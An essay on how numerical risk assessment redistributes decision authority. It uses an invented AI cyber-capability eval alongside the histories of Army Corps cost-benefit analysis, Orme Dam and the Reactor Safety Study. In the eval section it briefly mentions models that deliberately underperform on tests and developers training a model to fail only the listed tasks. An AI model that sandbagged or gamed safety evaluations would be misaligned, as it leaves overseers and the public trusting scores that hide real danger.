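# How quantified risk assessment redistributes authority over AI deployment

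## How a risk number comes to carry authority

Quantitative risk assessment estimates in numbers how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Governments have used it for decades to regulate nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals, often alongside cost-benefit analysis, which totals a decision's good and bad effects in money so that officials can compare them. More recently, the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers, or labs) have turned to related methods for their own products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and how it will respond to the results.

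An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it usually produces a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare models.

Authority over deployment means a recognised say in whether a company releases a model, when, and with what safeguards. A test can give new influence to the people who write its tasks or set its pass mark, and take some away from people whose standing came from experience and judgment. An invented example shows where in the process this can happen.

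### One eval, from tasks to release

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an unskilled person break into the computers that run a town's water supply. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can do the tasks, the developer takes some action, such as holding it back.

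The developer's security team cannot let the model attack a real waterworks, so it writes 100 tasks on simulated machines. Sixty require the model to find a single flaw in control software, and the other forty require it to chain several flaws together until it controls a pump. Before running any test, the team has already made a large judgment by choosing water over hospitals, and software flaws over tricking an employee into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such a list of dangers when the worry is human misuse, given enough help from specialists. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, since these may notice routes to harm that no human has thought of.

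The model solves 48 of the 60 easier tasks and 4 of the 40 harder ones, for a score of 52 out of 100. If the team averaged the success rates of the two groups (80% and 10%) instead of pooling the tasks, the score would be 45. If it allowed ten tries at each task and counted any success, the model might solve 57 of the easier tasks and 14 of the harder ones, for a score of 71. All three scores accurately describe the same model. Chance adds more uncertainty. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% margin of error around 52 is about ten points either way. A score can also be too low because the testers did not try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed.

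Next the team uses the score to claim that the model is dangerous because it gives real help to an unskilled attacker. The arithmetic doesn't establish this, so an expert has to make the link, perhaps with the help of a trial in which novices attempt the tasks with and without the model. If the score had been low, the team might have been tempted to claim that the model is harmless. Barnett and Thiergart explain that this inference holds only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. For example, an attacker could still get in using a model that cannot chain flaws together but can write an email that gets an engineer to hand over a password.

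The developer's safety framework, like Anthropic's, contains thresholds, which are levels of a measure at which the developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. In this case the threshold is 50. Perhaps a consultant thought that a model scoring below half would only frustrate a novice, but 40 or 60 would have been about as easy to defend. A lower threshold causes more needless delays, which hurt the company, while a higher one lets through more dangerous models, whose harm falls mostly on the town. That is a reason to care who picks the figure.

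The model scores 52, which is above the threshold. The chief executive can still hold it back, order a second run, cite the margin of error and release it anyway, or add a filter that blocks questions about control systems. She adds the filter and releases the model. Nobody has tested the filter against a determined user, so the decision to release depends on her judgment, although the company's announcement will probably mention the eval.

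### Capability, risk and acceptability

The 52 is a capability score. It describes what the model did on 100 tasks under one set of conditions. A probability of harm is a different quantity, and nobody can work it out from the model alone. Say that 200 people a year would attempt such an attack, that one in ten of them gets past the filter, and that the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 6%. The number of extra successful attacks to expect each year is then

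200 × 0.10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 1.

With 20 would-be attackers instead of 200, the same calculation gives one extra attack every ten years, though the capability score is still 52. A weaker model that raises the chance of success only from 1% to 2%, released to the original 200 with no filter, adds 200 × 1 × 0.01 = 2 attacks a year, twice as many as the more capable model adds with the same 200 people.

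A water customer, a shareholder and an engineer who uses the model to repair control software could all accept the estimate of one extra attack a year and still disagree about whether releasing the model is acceptable. They would be arguing over how large the benefits are, who receives them, and whether the people exposed to the danger had any choice. An analyst can include all this in the calculation by putting a price on a contaminated water supply, but somebody has to choose that price.

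People often conflate a model's capability, the probability of harm and whether that risk is acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart find this in current practice. When evaluators cannot get a model to do well on proxy tasks, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart mainly criticize the inference about capability, but the inference from capability to safety is just as weak. It lets the people who wrote the tasks decide what risk other people should accept, though nobody asked them to and they have no special knowledge of the question.

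### The five decisions

Any numerical test that governs a dangerous activity involves five decisions, and different people can hold each of them.

| Decision | What it covers | Who holds it in the water eval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Which harm to test for, with which tasks and which scoring rule | The developer's security team |
| Running it | Carrying out the test, including how much time and effort to spend | The same team |
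| Setting the threshold | The level at which some action should follow | The developer's managers |
| Acting on the result | Releasing, delaying or adding safeguards | The chief executive |
| Challenging it | Disputing the tasks, the score, the threshold or the action, with some chance of changing the outcome | Hardly anyone outside the company |

Studying a real case means finding out who made these decisions before and after the number was introduced. Before the water eval existed, the chief executive consulted a few engineers she trusted and then decided. Afterwards, the security team can make a release awkward for her, and she has to give some explanation if she releases a model over the threshold. The town has gained no authority over the decision. If a law required the company to publish its tasks and let a water regulator repeat the test, the regulator would share in the measurement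 and have solid grounds for a challenge.

Control of one decision can also undo control of another. If a regulator sets the threshold at 50 but the company writes the tasks, the threshold does little to constrain the company, which can lower its scores by making the tasks harder.

### Why weak officials adopt strict rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an influential account of why organisations submit to numerical rules. He found that the people who adopted the strictest rules were mainly in weak positions: unelected officials, professions that courts and regulators distrusted, and agencies with powerful rivals, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. This counts against the natural assumptions that officials and social scientists quantify in order to resemble physicists, or that experts use numbers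 to take power from everybody else. An official who decides by judgment can be accused of bias, whereas one who follows an explicit rule can point to the rule. Porter called the credibility gained this way "mechanical objectivity", where "objective" means that the procedure is impersonal, though it can still give the wrong answer.

American accountants fit the thesis well. Porter (1996) recounts in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that leading accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that published figures often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public should rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories, fearing that investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts. The accountants largely lost, and they set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission,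 the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything to them. Their figures remained indispensable, but they gave up most of their freedom to interpret them for investors. Porter sees the economists who carry out cost-benefit analysis in a similar position. He calls theirs "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because others let them take part in decisions on the understanding that they add nothing of their own.

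If Porter is right, groups with enough standing should be able to refuse such rules, and some have. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), cites the accountants and actuaries of Victorian England, who fended off government attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts. They asked the public to rely on their skill and argued that too much openness would cause needless alarm. High-energy physicists, at the top of the scientific hierarchy, also depend heavily on personal assessments of one another.

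Numerical rules shield the people who follow them, but they can also move authority away from those who work most closely with a patient or pupil. Porter writes that US regulators needed statistical tests of new drugs because medicine was so contested that their own discretion looked much like arbitrariness. The tests also gave the Food and Drug Administration more power over doctors. Mental testing in schools similarly strengthened principals against teachers, while calming parents who suspected that a school had held their child back unfairly.

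The thesis has limits, some of which Porter states himself. He grants that social scientists also had good scientific reasons to use statistics, and that accountants would use numbers anyway, since they deal in money. Rules also don't eliminate judgment. In the mid-twentieth century, statisticians disagreed, often bitterly, about whether to test hypotheses R. A. Fisher's way or Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's. Psychologists and economists wrote textbooks that blended the two approaches and taught the result as the one correct method, so students who followed the rules were relying on choices the textbooks didn't acknowledge. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, a survey of the sociological research, warn against any single account of what quantification does, which is a good reason to examine each case separately.

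### Commensuration and Goodhart's law

Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric" and analyse it as a form of power. The pooled score of 52 is a small example of commensuration, because it counts finding one flaw and seizing control of a pump as equal, though they are different abilities.

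The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a larger instance, the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. In Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, an interview about that work, Espeland points out that the magazine applied one formula to every school, including schools with quite different missions, such as training lawyers for public service. Deans tried to resist but failed because they could not control who applied or where applicants chose to go. Those choices affected the rankings, so deans had to court applicants, who had been among the least powerful people involved. Espeland calls this a "weird reversal of power". Many deans felt they knew what was best for their school but could not do it because they were held to a formula they had not written.

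The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities start to use it for control. Ossandón and colleagues report that law school staff put a lot of energy into producing material for the rankings, and that some thought they should have spent it on more valuable work. Associate deans knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low. In the water example, the developer could train the model to fail at the 100 tasks on the list. The score might drop from 52 to 30 while the model remained just as good at attacks that aren't on the list.

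Commensuration, which means putting different things on a common scale, loses information even when nobody reacts to the resulting number. Goodhart's law applies only when someone has both a motive and the means to influence the number, so the danger is greatest when the organisation being tested also chooses the measure or carries out the measurement.

### The case for explicit numbers

Defenders of quantification argue that it often replaces the discretion of a few people whom nobody can check. Porter, whom critics of numbers often cite, makes part of this case himself. In Florin and Porter's interview *the greatest number*, he warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. They may well respond to the suffering of people near them and overlook the rest, and those who seem different fare worst, even when nobody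 means harm. He says a rule that nobody may bend "enforces a kind of equality", and adds that professional discretion can still temper the rules.

Numbers also give outsiders something to check. When officials do not collect data, critics have little evidence with which to challenge their reassurances. Ravetz contrasts the closed, informal and paternalistic British style of regulation with the open, explicit, quantitative and adversarial American style, and finds faults in both. As an example of the British style's failings, he attributes the "mad cow" epidemic among British cattle largely to government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected animals and herds.

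A calculation also exposes assumptions. Anyone who doubts that 200 people a year would attack a waterworks can put 20 into the formula and see the estimate fall by a factor of ten. A critic can't make this kind of correction when an executive announces that her experts consider the risk low. Ravetz observed that in environmental risk assessment everyone had come to accept that values and assumptions influence the results, and that admitting this had made the field stronger.

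Most of these advantages depend on disclosure, because a critic cannot change an input that the company keeps secret. In the same Issues in Science and Technology review, Ravetz argues that when analysts hide the uncertainty in their inputs, the outputs are meaningless and people believe them only because they are numbers. He cites the calculations behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s. An eval with secret tasks and an unexplained threshold can fail the public in much the same way, even if the people who ran it were careful.

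Barnett and Thiergart think developers should run evals even when they cannot justify the assumptions behind them, because the results still carry information. But developers should not then use those results to argue that a system is safe. To make that argument, a developer would have to list its assumptions, defend them, and submit the defence to outside experts. If the experts found it inadequate, regulation could require the developer to stop. A model could then pass every test and still not be released because the experts did not accept the reasons for trusting the tests.

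## Dams and the benefit-cost ratio

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and shipping channels for civilian use. It is one of Porter's main examples of an agency that adopted strict numerical rules because it had powerful rivals. Its rule was the benefit-cost ratio, which is the estimated money value of a project's benefits divided by its estimated costs. A ratio above 1 means that, on those estimates, the project is worth building.

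The Corps made rough calculations of this kind before any law required them. In 1927 Congress told it to study the country's major rivers for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control, and over the next decade it produced many "308 reports", named after the House document that ordered them. According to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps relied on these early calculations to impose discipline on a fast-growing programme.

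### The Flood Control Act of 1936

Until the early twentieth century, the federal government dealt with floods piecemeal. *The Origins and Development of Federal Flood Control Policy* (Jenkins and Gray, 2025) traces how three laws over two decades, the last of them the Flood Control Act of 1936, made flood control a clear federal responsibility. That meant federal money, which members of Congress wanted for their districts. According to a case study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, members took a 1935 bill of projects recommended by the Army Corps of Engineers and added numerous others that the Corps had not considered. This caused such a controversy that Congress abandoned the whole bill.

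The following year, the U.S. Congress passed an Act stating that the federal government should take part in flood-control works if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs, and if people's lives and social security were otherwise at risk. Porter, quoted by the National Research Council, called the Act a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

The phrase "to whomsoever" let engineers add up everyone's gains and set them against everyone's losses, so a $2 million gain to landowners downstream would outweigh a $1 million loss to a village under the reservoir, even if nobody compensated the villagers. The clause did not specify which effects to count, over how many years, or at what interest rate. Congress still voted on each project, but the Corps now had to produce the figure that a project needed to reach a vote.

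Much of the procedure was ordinary engineering. The main benefit of a flood-control dam is the damage it prevents. An engineer can express this as an annual sum by multiplying the damage a flood would do by its yearly likelihood. If a flood that would do $100 million of damage has a one-in-fifty chance of happening in any year, preventing it is worth $2 million a year. Other parts of the procedure required less obvious choices, and those caused trouble.

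### Rivals and the Green Book

Early in the century most people accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise them. In *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of *Trust in Numbers*, Porter dates the change to about 1940, when utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures. Federal dams competed with the utilities to supply electricity, and federal waterways competed with the railroads to carry freight.

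The railroads had a reasonable complaint about how the Corps valued waterways. An article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that the benefit of a waterway is roughly the tonnage it carries times the saving on each ton. The Corps measured that saving by comparing the prices that railroads and barge lines charged, when it should have compared what the transport cost to provide. Suppose a railroad charges $10 a ton for a service that costs it $7, and a barge line charges $6 for one that costs it $5. Going by prices, the saving is $4 a ton, but the country saves only $2 worth of labour, fuel and equipment. On five million tons a year, using prices doubles the estimated benefit from $10 million to $20 million. The Corps had known about such faults for some years before it began to overhaul its procedures in 1960.

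Porter thinks the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' decisive fights were with other parts of the government, especially the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that builds dams and irrigation works in the West. In *Water Resources People and Issues*, an oral history series from the Corps, one interviewee recalls the Corps and the Bureau disputing the Pine Flat project in California. The agencies could not settle such disputes by comparing ratios, because they calculated them differently. Around 1950 the Corps generally used a rate of 4 to 5% to convert uneven future benefits into an annual average, the Bureau used 2.5%, and Agriculture used 2%. A $10 million benefit due in fifty years was worth about $3.7 million at Agriculture's rate and $0.9 million at 5%.

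In 1946 the agencies set up a subcommittee to agree on a common method. Its report, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), became known as the Green Book. The subcommittee found that the agencies counted different effects as benefits and costs, measured them differently, and did not always measure costs as fully as benefits. It proposed a 2.5% rate for calculating the annual cost of federal investments, a rate of at least 4% for private costs and for benefits that arrive late, and a 100-year limit on the period of analysis.

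It also warned against choosing the design with the highest ratio. A small dam that costs $10 million and yields $20 million has a ratio of 2 and a net benefit of $10 million. A larger dam on the same site that costs $50 million and yields $75 million has a ratio of 1.5 but a net benefit of $25 million. The subcommittee would have favored the larger dam, provided that each separable addition to its size paid for itself.

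The parent committee adopted the Green Book only "as a basis for consideration", which left each agency free to carry on as before. In Porter's account, negotiation failed to produce uniform methods, and the agencies then had to justify their makeshift techniques with economic theory. This gave economists a say in the methods. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers began the economic quantification of public works as a practical programme and economists joined later.

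### How the discount rate decides a project

A dam costs money now and produces benefits over generations. To compare the costs and benefits, analysts discount future benefits, reducing them at a fixed rate for each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit of $103 next year is worth $100 today.

Take a dam that costs $100 million at the start and yields $5 million a year for 100 years, with no running costs. At 3% the present value of the benefits, in millions of dollars, is

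5 × (1 − 1.03^−100) / 0.03 ≈ 158,

which gives a ratio of 1.58. Other rates give very different answers.

| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $183 million | 1.83 |
| 3% | $158 million | 1.58 |
| 4% | $123 million | 1.23 |
| 5% | $99 million | 0.99 |
| 6% | $83 million | 0.83 |

The dam breaks even at a discount rate of just under 5%. Even if engineers agreed on every physical fact about it, from the strength of the rock to the height of the worst flood, the person who chose between 3% and 6% would still decide whether it met the condition in the 1936 Act. The number of years counted can also decide this. At 3% over 30 years instead of 100, the ratio falls to 0.98.

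Money spent on a dam could have earned a return elsewhere, which favours a discount rate close to what private investments pay, but a high rate makes benefits a century from now almost disappear. The Green Book subcommittee based its 2.5% rate on the yield of long-term government bonds, while conceding that this might not fully reflect society's preference for having goods sooner. It used 4% for private investors, so the same dam would have a benefit-cost ratio of 1.83 if the government built it and 1.23 if a utility did, and a utility might understandably object. *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) described the assumptions in these analyses as central to which projects go ahead, at a time when Congress wanted more projects than the Corps could deliver.

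### Orme Dam and the Yavapai

The best-documented fight over measuring everything in a decision on a single scale concerned a dam that the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. Wendy Espeland, who later studied the law school rankings, described it in *The Struggle for Water* (1998) and in an earlier article, *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994). She had worked for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam.

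The reservoir behind Orme Dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a small community of Yavapai had lived since 1903 on a fraction of their ancestral land. The Bureau promoted the project for about thirty years without mentioning them in its reports. When Congress authorised the dam in 1968, the Bureau's engineers, who had dominated the agency since its founding, made almost all the decisions about it that Congress did not.

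The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, changed this slowly. It requires federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental and social effects of major projects, compare alternatives (including doing nothing), and involve the public. In the Bureau's first statement devoted to Orme Dam, in 1976, outside consultants reasoned that because the Yavapai had survived earlier forced removals, their culture had strong "survival elements" and would probably survive another. Opposition on the reservation organised partly in response to the statement, which the Bureau later withdrew.

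In 1978 the Bureau began its largest and most expensive study to date. Those in charge were planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts whom the agency had been forced to hire to comply with the Act. They had little standing among the engineers and were trying to establish some authority of their own. They also sincerely believed that an explicit, rational method would give the public's preferences a proper place and include information the Bureau had often left out because it was hard to quantify or counted against a dam.

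The study was commensuration on a large scale. Economists priced the land. A survey converted people's preferences into numbers by asking how they would trade one goal off against another. A "Social Well Being Account" gave each plan a single figure, which combined weighted ratings of the removal of the Yavapai, the removal of a smaller group of other residents and the reduction in flooding. The National Environmental Policy Act required a comparison of the plans, but it did not require any of these methods.

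Most Yavapai cooperated with the interviewers because refusing seemed too risky, but they rejected the terms. They regarded the land as part of who they were, and thought selling it would be like selling one's mother. One elder told Espeland that "White men like to count things that aren't there." The government had tentatively offered $33 million, and officials and politicians often took the Yavapai's refusal to name a price for a bargaining tactic.

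She argues that what the framework left out was more than a matter of finding the right price, because the analysts scored each plan by the future changes it would cause. The Yavapai's history was the same under every plan, so it could not count as an effect of any of them. Theodore Roosevelt's order creating the reservation had promised that nobody would force them off it, and one man asked where in all the studies it said "You shouldn't break a promise". The analysts gave the land's significance a large weight in the social assessment, and they could have put a higher price on the land, but a reader could not have learned from a larger number that the government was about to break its word. The method also had no formal way to show that one group would lose their homes and another would gain the water.

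So in September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the community, took their case to the state capitol in Phoenix, walking 32 miles over three days in temperatures that reached 110°F. They presented the march as a re-enactment of an 1875 removal in which many of their ancestors had died, a history that the study had left out. The march attracted wide and sympathetic press coverage. Later that year James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, surprised many people by deciding against Orme Dam. He chose a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one at a different site.

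Espeland credits the formal planning process as well as the protest for the outcome. In a footnote she argues that without the legal duty to prepare alternatives, nobody would have devised the compromise and Orme Dam would surely have been built. The march gave Watt a reason to look for an alternative to the dam, and the study had already supplied one. The process had also forced the Bureau to acknowledge that the Yavapai existed and to publish claims about them that they could attack. These advantages came from the duty to consider other plans in public, not from putting a price on the land.

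### Did the numbers defend the Corps or dress up its choices?

Porter's thesis fits the Bureau's analysts well. They were the weakest group in an engineers' agency, distrusted both inside and outside it, and they chose the most impersonal method available. The thesis fits the Corps slightly differently. The Corps had too many friends in Congress to be called weak, but it had no mandate of its own to favour one member's district over another's, and a ratio let it refuse a project without appearing to take sides. The timing also supports Porter, because the Corps saw little need for uniform methods while people trusted it, and the pressure for them grew once powerful opponents stopped trusting it.

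A sceptic would answer that the Corps and its patrons decided what they wanted to build and then found the numbers, and there is also some evidence for this. In the Corps's oral history, one veteran recalled that the agency kept estimating costs at 1940 prices for so long that it seemed to be using low figures to get projects authorised, with the true cost emerging after Congress had approved the work. Another interviewee doubted that later refinements had improved the answers, though "at least it looks better". He added that a congressman worries much less than his colleagues about the ratio of a project in his own district. The problem extends beyond the Corps. Using what they describe as the largest dataset of its kind, Flyvbjerg and Bester found that forecasts for public investments systematically underestimate costs and overestimate benefits.

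The Cato Institute's case study covers the Chehalis River in Washington State. The Corps likes to build dams, and local leaders wanted one, but in 1944 the Corps found that dams there would cost 153% of their benefits, even with generous allowances. When local governments asked again in 1966, no new site had a benefit-cost ratio above 0.4, and nobody built a dam. This suggests that the ratio was not just for show, since the Corps could surely have found a more favorable one.

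After severe floods in 2007, local governments formed their own Flood Authority and commissioned their own study. In 2009 the study put the combined benefit-cost ratio for two dams at 2.02 over 30 years. The consultants had counted a $300 million benefit from not having to raise Interstate 5, although it was unclear whether anyone would have raised the road otherwise. Without that benefit, the dams' costs would have exceeded their benefits. The study counted only the costs of construction and maintenance. The consulting firm had a budget of $480,000 for the next phase, but after spending $250,000 it would receive the rest only if it had found no "fatal flaws", and it found none.

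The organisation choosing the measure had changed between these studies, while the river had stayed much the same. Porter explains why an agency under attack would adopt a rule, and the sceptic explains how people then use the discretion that the rule leaves them. The two accounts are compatible, because a ratio is useful as cover only if it sometimes stops a project that somebody powerful wants. Members of Congress evidently thought it could stop such projects. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Letter from Congress to LBJ on Corps of Engineers Standards* (2016) records that in February 1966 sixteen of them, mostly senior members of the committees that controlled the money and the projects, protested to President Johnson about new Corps standards. Also in 1966, the White House proposed letting a new Secretary of Transportation rewrite the standards.

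Defenders of the method say that such disputes are about its application. *How Congress Can Improve the Army Civil Works Program*, testimony to the Senate in 2002, argued that economic theory supplies "clear and objective standards", and that nearly all controversies over Corps studies concern either the quality of the estimates or subjective trade-offs between economic benefits and other goals. This fairly describes many of the disputes, but it is a large concession. The Yavapai lost their argument inside the study over those trade-offs, which economic theory could not have settled.

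### The rules now

The 1936 condition still shapes the Corps's work. For decades its planners followed 1983 federal guidelines focused on national economic development, and they sought authorisation from Congress when a project's economic benefits to the nation exceeded its costs. In 2004 the National Research Council criticised this use of the ratio as a strict decision rule and recommended treating the analysis as information for a decision, because the totals do not show who gains and who loses, the estimates may be very uncertain, and money may not measure everything that matters. Waterway users had a different objection. According to an industry-backed study in the trade publication The Waterways Journal, the Corps omits benefits to third parties that other agencies count.

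The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers now evaluates proposed water investments under a rule it issued in December 2024, which took effect in January 2025 (*33 CFR Part 234*). The rule implements newer federal principles under which agencies weigh economic, environmental and social effects, including those not given a monetary value. The Corps has less freedom to set the discount rate than it had in the 1940s, because a 1974 statute ties the rate for these projects to the yield on long-term government bonds.

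In July 2025 the Army rescinded most of the Corps's own procedures under the National Environmental Policy Act, keeping only the sections that define which activities the procedures cover and which kinds of action need no detailed review, according to a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2025) fact sheet. The Corps now follows procedures that the Defense Department issued a few days earlier. The Act still requires agencies to consider alternatives, and the 2024 rule has its own section on the final set of alternatives that planners must compare.

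## The Reactor Safety Study and the probability of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers could not estimate the chance of a meltdown from past accidents, the way the chance of a flood is estimated from decades of river records, because no American plant of the ordinary water-cooled type had ever had a meltdown. By 1975 those plants had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A standard statistical rule divides 3 by the years observed to find the highest rate consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence. That gives 3/200, or one meltdown in about 67 reactor-years, which would mean more than one a year in a fleet of 100. The operating record was too short to show that the true rate was far lower, so anyone who wanted to show that had to calculate the rate by other means.

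Probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate the chance of an accident, and then estimates the harm that would follow. Its first full-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study from 1972 to 1975. It began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished that agency and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final report.

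### An agency in need of a number

The Atomic Energy Commission already had a 1957 estimate from Brookhaven National Laboratory that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Critics of nuclear power welcomed the estimate. The agency polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. A 1965 update, which the agency didn't publish, raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown.

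*The Origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock (2021), describes the attempts to add a reassuring probability to the update. One contractor estimated a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second method gave a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the agency's staff judged the estimates useless.

Manufacturers' figures were also unreliable. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the agency's independent safety committee, warned that reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency far more often than people had assumed. General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, told his superiors that the manufacturers were using "fake probabilities".

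Until 1966, officials could argue that the containment building would hold in any accident. Then reviewers realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. After that, officials had to concede that a disaster was possible and argue that it was very unlikely.

Political pressure grew at the same time. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update, and the agency refused but promised him a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the agency to consider more hazards under the National Environmental Policy Act. The agency had left the worst accidents out of its environmental statements as too improbable to be credible, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to see the evidence for that judgment. Some in Congress and the White House wanted to break the agency up. Porter would expect an agency in this position to turn to impersonal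 calculation. This one did, and it also hired an outsider to lead the new study.

The commissioners still wanted a particular answer. James Ramey, the most influential of them, had a section added that compared reactors with everyday dangers such as cars and lifts. He resisted any estimate of casualties, saying, "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it." He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Rasmussen had barely begun the detailed work, and Wellock calls the figure "more judgment than method". Saul Levine, the staff member who ran the study day to day, instead wanted a tool that regulators could use on hard technical problems.

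### From failure rates to a meltdown

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Bell Labs developed the technique for the US missile programme in 1962 and illustrated it with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks and the gas stays on. The gas can stay on if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails. Suppose the relief valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck and each of the other parts has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Small probabilities joined by "or" roughly add, so the chance that the gas stays on is about 3 in 100. Probabilities joined by "and" multiply, so the chance of a burst is about 1/1,000 × 3/100, or 3 in 100,000.

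An event tree runs forwards. It starts with an initiating fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Fault trees supply the probability for each branch. Take a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years at a given reactor, with two safety systems that each fail 1 time in 100. The reactor melts down only if both fail, so the yearly chance is

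1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

Nobody could observe an event that rare, but engineers could collect data on pipes and pumps. The study's team collected such data for thousands of accident paths. It then matched the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, producing 140,000 combinations.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the systems fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the NRC, gives the example of two pumps that both fail because somebody maintained both of them badly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of the first system's failures also disable the second. Once the first system has failed, the chance that the second is out of action is no longer 0.01 but

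0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The yearly chance of a meltdown is then 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 0.109, or about 1.1 in a million, nearly eleven times the first answer. If the shared fraction were a hundredth instead of a tenth, the result would be only about twice the first answer. Shared failures are uncommon, so the analyst often has little data for choosing between a tenth and a hundredth, and that choice can change the estimate more than anything known about the pumps.

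### Reactors and meteorites

The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. But the study estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would do so. For a person living near a reactor, the estimated yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

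The reactor figure came from multiplying estimates for an event nobody had seen, unlike the car figure, which came from counting 55,791 deaths. The summary gave the nuclear probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way. The charts counted only deaths soon after an accident, on the grounds that comparable long-term data didn't exist for other disasters. This made reactors look much safer. By the summary's figures, an accident at the one-in-a-million level would kill fewer than ten people early on but cause about 170 extra cancers a year, with the rate declining over several decades.

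Rasmussen's team stated that it had "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and left that judgment to a broader part of society. The NRC was less careful in its press release, which presented the low risk compared with other hazards as the study's overall conclusion. The NRC's chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained to the NRC that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC's chairman offered a technical review instead, and seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis spent a year on it.

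In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. The study also overstated some risks, for example by giving little credit to operators who improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a serious fire in 1975. The reviewers found the study "inscrutable" because even a specialist could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end.

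The same reviewers judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could apply it well enough to be highly confident that the meltdown rate was well below the limit set by experience, such as 3/200. Confirming a very small probability directly would take generations of operation. A similar difficulty applies to Anthropic's risk reports, because they also concern disasters that have not happened.

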